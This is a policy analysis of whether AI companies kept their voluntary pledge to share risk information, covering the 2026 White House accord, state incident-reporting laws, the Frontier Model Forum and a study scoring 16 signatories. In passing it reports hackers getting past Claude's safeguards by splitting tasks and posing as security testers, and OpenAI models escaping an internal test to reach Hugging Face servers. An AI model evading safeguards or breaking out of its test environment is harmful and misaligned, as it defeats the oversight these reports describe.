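On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's new term for AI. Of the six, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia had made the 2023 commitments, and xAI had not. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to four layers of oversight. Under the accord, they should monitor their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

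Mascellino's account of the text includes no duty to share risk information with the government or other companies. The internal team and the auditor report to the company's own board. An auditor might well discover that Company A had known about the play trick for months, but A could satisfy these terms by fixing it without telling anyone outside the company. The regular meetings resemble the firm duty from 2023, which the FMF's members had fulfilled three years earlier. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the deal as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

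### What companies have told officials

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry group, set up an arrangement for sharing information. It did not extend to governments for at least its first year, and in May 2026 the FMF was still planning to "explore" sharing with government partners. Individual companies could brief officials on their own. The FMF said a developer might tell an agency about a new capability, an emerging threat, or early results from its red-teaming.

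Meserole's testimony in June suggests such briefings had not reached enough people. He said the hacking skills of the latest models followed a trend going back nearly two years, yet policymakers' awareness of it had been "relatively low". If companies had regularly told officials what they were seeing, the newest models should have surprised them less. This evidence is indirect, however, because staff at CAISI may have understood the trend while members of Congress did not.

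He also asked for clearer rules on when the public could obtain information that companies give the government voluntarily. The request is reasonable because a company that describes a working jailbreak to an agency needs to know that a records request won't make the description public. But the same rules could keep the public from learning whether any company had made such a report, unless agencies published the number of reports they received.

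There are a few documented warnings. The best example is from September 2025, when Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. It concluded that the Chinese state was behind the attacks. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking steps and pretending to be a security firm testing its defenses. Anthropic said it notified affected organizations and coordinated with authorities while it investigated, and it published an account that November. The promise calls for companies to tell governments about attempts like this to circumvent safeguards. However, the only public evidence that Anthropic did so is its own statement, and the company did not identify the authorities or say what it gave them.

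In February 2026, OpenAI sent a House committee on competition with China a letter that Meserole cites as evidence on adversarial distillation, the covert copying of models. The letter counts as warning lawmakers about a threat, but it also served OpenAI's commercial interests, as did the companies' cooperation with one another against copying.

### Do the new reporting laws replace the promise?

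The companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" took effect. Several states have since passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents, so a company might argue that the voluntary promise no longer applies.

The FMF's May brief gives a good reason to doubt this. It distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority triggered by a particular event. If A's tester finds the play trick before anyone has misused it, telling the government is information sharing, but if someone uses the trick to grow a virus and people die, A has an incident to report. The FMF considers near misses and early warning signs better suited to voluntary sharing.

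California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. The term covers catastrophic harm, as well as deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A jailbreak found in laboratory testing would not normally qualify.

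Companies may not have to report even a serious security breach. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report the following month. But according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), state laws do not cover the incident, and the White House framework has no process for reporting such incidents publicly. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, said in comments published by the institute that voluntary reports had proved insufficient, and called for mandatory reporting with powers to investigate.

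One part of SB 53 resembles continuous sharing. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must give the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This overlaps with the promise to share information about dangerous capabilities, but it covers only internal use.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. New York will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the Illinois law is similar. Faster reports will help officials respond, but they will come after something has gone wrong. None of the three laws requires one company to warn the others, though such warnings were half of what the companies promised to work toward.

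These laws do not appear to cover substantially the same issues as the information-sharing commitment, even if they come close to replacing the separate promise to publish safety reports. They could also make the commitment harder to keep. The FMF warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part in a sharing forum exposes them to reporting duties. A company's lawyer might therefore advise against describing a near miss to other members until the company is sure it was not a reportable incident.

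## What did outside reviews and the companies' own accounts conclude?

The two most detailed outside reviews broadly agreed that the companies had joined bodies through which they could share risk information, but that there was little public evidence they had shared any. The companies' own progress statements mostly describe memberships, published research and events.

### The first anniversary

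In July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done about each of the eight commitments. All except Inflection answered. The resulting article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (Heikkila, 2024), gave information sharing the verdict "More work is needed".

The companies mainly cited the Frontier Model Forum, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and their research with academics. None of this was an example of a company warning a competitor or a government about a particular danger.

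Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told Heikkila he doubted that working with the FMF, a nonprofit the companies funded themselves, was in the spirit of the commitments. But he thought it might let competitors share safety information they would otherwise keep to themselves, which could reduce risks even if the public never saw it. Both points have held up fairly well. The FMF has since reported that its members exchange jailbreaks, but it has published very little that would let anyone check this.

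### What the companies said for themselves

In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories asking what they had done about each numbered commitment and about a separate 2024 accord on AI and elections. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) concluded that voluntary commitments are no substitute for enforceable rules, but it was assessing the elections accord, not the White House promise. The companies' replies to the letter include some of their fullest accounts of how they thought they were keeping that promise.

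In its reply, Google listed five activities under information sharing. It had contributed tools to a US government program that gives researchers access to AI resources, and signed another set of voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. It had also helped write guidance on releasing models safely, worked on a shared safety benchmark, and helped launch a public competition to find blind spots in how image generators handle harmful content. The competition comes closest to sharing information about ways around safeguards, but it was open to anyone, so it wasn't a private warning. Google mentioned the FMF only under red-teaming, as a partner in a $10 million research fund. This placement may be an accident of drafting, though the FMF's members did not sign their information-sharing agreement until two months later.

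Inflection cited a safety benchmark it had published, as well as workshops and panels with government, academia and nonprofits. It said these events covered attempts to get around safeguards, but it didn't name any of the events or describe anything it had told a competitor.

Google and Inflection also answered different versions of the promise. Google quoted the full text's heading, which says companies will "work toward" sharing information. Inflection used the fact sheet's stronger sentence, which commits companies to share it. Neither reply gives an example that would clearly meet the stronger version.

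Amazon sent a general statement instead of addressing each commitment. Schrantz (2025), replying for the company, cited its membership in the FMF and its part in a federal cybersecurity agency's AI initiative, which aimed in part to identify ways to improve information sharing between government and industry. The initiative is an example of working toward sharing, since the participants were still discussing how to do it.

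According to Wang and colleagues, Meta claimed to have fulfilled the commitment by publishing material about what its models can and cannot do. They rejected this claim because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. For the same reason, they did not count the more than 20 articles Salesforce had published, although these were of some use to governments and other companies. Microsoft issued a progress statement before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, but Wang and colleagues found no mention in its public documents of a channel for telling the government about Microsoft's own models.

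Anthropic once had the clearest account. Wang and colleagues praised a page on its website that listed every voluntary commitment it had made alongside what it had done to meet it. The company later deleted the White House commitments from its website, in March 2025, and now arranges its progress page by theme. In the July 2026 version, the section on sharing risk information cites the FMF, testing by the American and British government institutes, and work with academics and other experts. It links these activities to a G7 code of conduct and two sets of pledges made in Seoul, but not to the White House promise. The section shows which channels Anthropic uses, but doesn't help readers check whether the company has kept that promise.

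### How researchers scored 16 companies

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani tried to replace such accounts with a common standard. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, and answered each one for all 16 signatories, for a total of 480 judgments.

The researchers used only what the companies had made public by December 31, 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety policies. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis so that each company would control its own score through what it published. They collected the main documents by hand, then used an AI search tool to look for any they had missed.

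Two of the four researchers independently scored every company, and all four discussed the disagreements. The two scorers had initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 75.6%. Two people answering yes or no by tossing a coin would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, though Wang and colleagues call it substantial. They attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording, which made them hard for anyone to apply, including the companies.

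Four of the indicators cover information sharing. The criteria, which appear in Wang and colleagues' longer preprint, are fairly strict:

- **Sharing with companies:** The information must not already be public, and the main purpose must be safety. Commercial partnerships don't count.
- **Sharing with government:** The same conditions apply, and the company must use a lasting channel that it takes part in on its own initiative. Testimony to the Senate doesn't count.
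- **Joining a forum:** The forum must be dedicated to developing standards and best practices for frontier AI safety.
- **A forum that shares risk information:** The forum must handle sensitive information and restrict both who can join and what members do with it.

In the published version, all 16 companies had joined a forum, because they all belonged to the AI Safety Institute Consortium. Nine (56.3%) shared information with other companies, and seven (43.8%) belonged to a forum that shared risk information. Only two (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, shared information with government.

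The preprint breaks the results down by company:

| Companies | Shares with companies | Shares with government | Joined a forum | Forum shares risk information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 75% |
| IBM | Yes | No | Yes | No | 50% |
| Stability AI | No | No | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI | No | No | Yes | No | 25% |

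The two versions differ slightly. Seven companies share information with other companies according to the preprint, and nine according to the published article, which doesn't name the additional two. The average score for information sharing is 50% in the preprint and about 53% when calculated from the published article's figures.

Some of the individual judgments are debatable. IBM earned its point for sharing with companies by belonging to the AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and researchers, although the scorers cited no non-public information shared through it. They denied the same point to Adobe and Inflection, which belonged to other industry groups, because they saw no sign of private sharing there. Stability AI earned its extra point for its commitments about sharing information on child sexual abuse material, which is a serious safety risk but a different subject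 from jailbreaks that help someone make a weapon.

### Where Amazon's 75% comes from

Amazon received three of the four points. It got one for joining the consortium and two for its membership in the FMF, which counted both as sharing information with other companies and as belonging to a forum that shares risk information. The scorers found no evidence that Amazon shared information with government.

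Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2024, three months before the FMF's members signed their agreement to share non-public information, so their scores don't reflect it. Before the agreement, the FMF's known work in this area consisted largely of briefings on research that its members had already published. The scorers wrote that the FMF "shares information as described", but they cited Amazon's own progress statement.

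Without those two points, Amazon would score 25%, the same as Apple, which had the lowest overall score in the study. Google, Meta and Microsoft would also fall to 25%, and OpenAI and Anthropic to 50%. Anthropic would have a good case for keeping one of its points, though, because it briefed other developers early about many-shot jailbreaking. The scorers gave Anthropic the point for belonging to the FMF, as they did for Amazon, and did not cite the briefing.

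Removing both points from every member may be too harsh. Before the agreement, the FMF had helped notify researchers at other companies about some findings, and members may have exchanged more in private. The FMF now reports actual exchanges, which strengthens the case for awarding the points. But at the end of 2024, the scores mainly measured which companies had joined the FMF.

### The same test in 2026

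Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic the government point for their testing agreements with the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the same rule, Google and Microsoft would now get the point too, because they signed similar agreements in May 2026. The updated scores below are this report's own calculation, which adds those two points to the preprint's scores and leaves every other point as it was at the end of 2024.

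Google's and Microsoft's scores for information sharing rise from 75% to 100%, which raises the average from 50% to about 53%. The number of signatories that share information with government rises from two to four, or 25% of all signatories. Amazon and Meta stay at 75% because neither is publicly known to have such an agreement. xAI has one but has no score because it is not a signatory.

Four companies would then have full marks, but a company can get full marks without telling anyone about a particular danger. Suppose Company A knows about the play trick, has joined the consortium and the FMF, and has signed an agreement with CAISI. It would score 100% even if it never mentioned the trick to anyone. Government testers might find the trick themselves, but the score doesn't depend on whether they do.

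### Why a zero may also be wrong

The method can also score a company too low. Suppose Company A stays out of the FMF and has no agreement with CAISI, but telephones Companies B and C on the day it finds the trick and then briefs a government agency. If it publishes nothing about those calls, it gets no points for them. It might score only 25%, for belonging to the consortium, even though it shared the information as the promise intended.

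Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero means their search found no sufficient public evidence, so a company could score zero even if it had shared a great deal. They note that a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government or a competitor. They still think it fair to judge companies on public documents, because the companies made the promises publicly and say they favor transparency.

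Wang and colleagues awarded no points for at least one real channel, the confidential reports that the Biden administration required from developers of the largest models. Because these reports were compulsory, they may not have met the rule that a company must share on its own initiative, but they show that a lack of public evidence is a poor guide to what officials have received.

The study excluded news reports, so the April 2026 report that three companies were exchanging information about model copying could not have earned any of them a point.

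Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require a public progress report, for example six months after signing. In it, companies could name the channels they had used to share risk information, without describing any jailbreaks.

### Would the companies have acted anyway?

Even a complete list of what companies shared would not show how much of it they shared because of the promise. This is partly why Wang and colleagues wanted progress reports, in which companies would have to explain what they had changed.

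The companies' own accounts suggest that much of the work would have gone ahead even without the promise. Google told the Brennan Center that the commitments built on work it had begun in 2014. Amazon said it had "continue[d] to invest" in safety since signing. The FMF's four founders announced it five days after making the promise, so they had almost certainly planned it beforehand, although the negotiations with the White House could have encouraged them.

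Comparing signatories with other companies supports the same conclusion. Joining a forum was the only information-sharing indicator that all 16 signatories met, and they met it through a consortium most of whose members had never made the promise. xAI, which hadn't made the promise either, accepted government testing. Only two of the 16 signatories had testing agreements with the US government by the end of 2024. Since all 16 had made essentially the same promise, something else must explain why those two went further.

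The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69% across all eight commitments, while the eight that signed that September averaged about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. That seems likely, since several of the later signatories mainly build products around other companies' models and have fewer dangerous capabilities of their own to report.

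The public promise may still have helped safety staff persuade cautious lawyers that talking to competitors was acceptable, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it. But the evidence is too weak to attribute any particular exchange of information to the promise.

### Complying on paper

By the first anniversary of the commitments, critics were faulting the companies' overall compliance. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (July 2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, said most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often in weak ways. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said the companies had the "trappings" of responsible development without much of the follow-through.

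Both were discussing the commitments in general. Stein-Perlman's main example was the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta had reward programs that arguably complied but excluded jailbreaks. A company that gives outsiders less reason to report jailbreaks will probably have fewer to share. The complaint also fits the information-sharing promise well, because its firm duty requires so little.

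Other critics doubted that voluntary promises could ever be enough. Merve Hickok, a lecturer quoted by the University of Michigan School of Information, saw some good practices after a year but said companies were "nowhere near" where they needed to be on governance and protecting rights. Harris (2024) told a Senate committee that the commitments were positive steps but not enough, because when one technology company behaves responsibly, a less responsible competitor can take its customers. His argument, also a general one, applies only partly to sharing risk information, because a company that warns its competitors about a jailbreak helps them without necessarily making its own product less attractive.

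Defenders told Transformer that voluntary commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation, and let policymakers see how a rule might work before making it law. The claim about speed is only partly right for information sharing. The companies founded the FMF within days, but its members took 20 months to agree on how to exchange confidential information. The argument for testing a rule first is stronger. When senators proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing AI risk information in July 2026, the FMF's members had been operating under their agreement for more than a year, so Congress could study a working example if the companies were willing to describe it.
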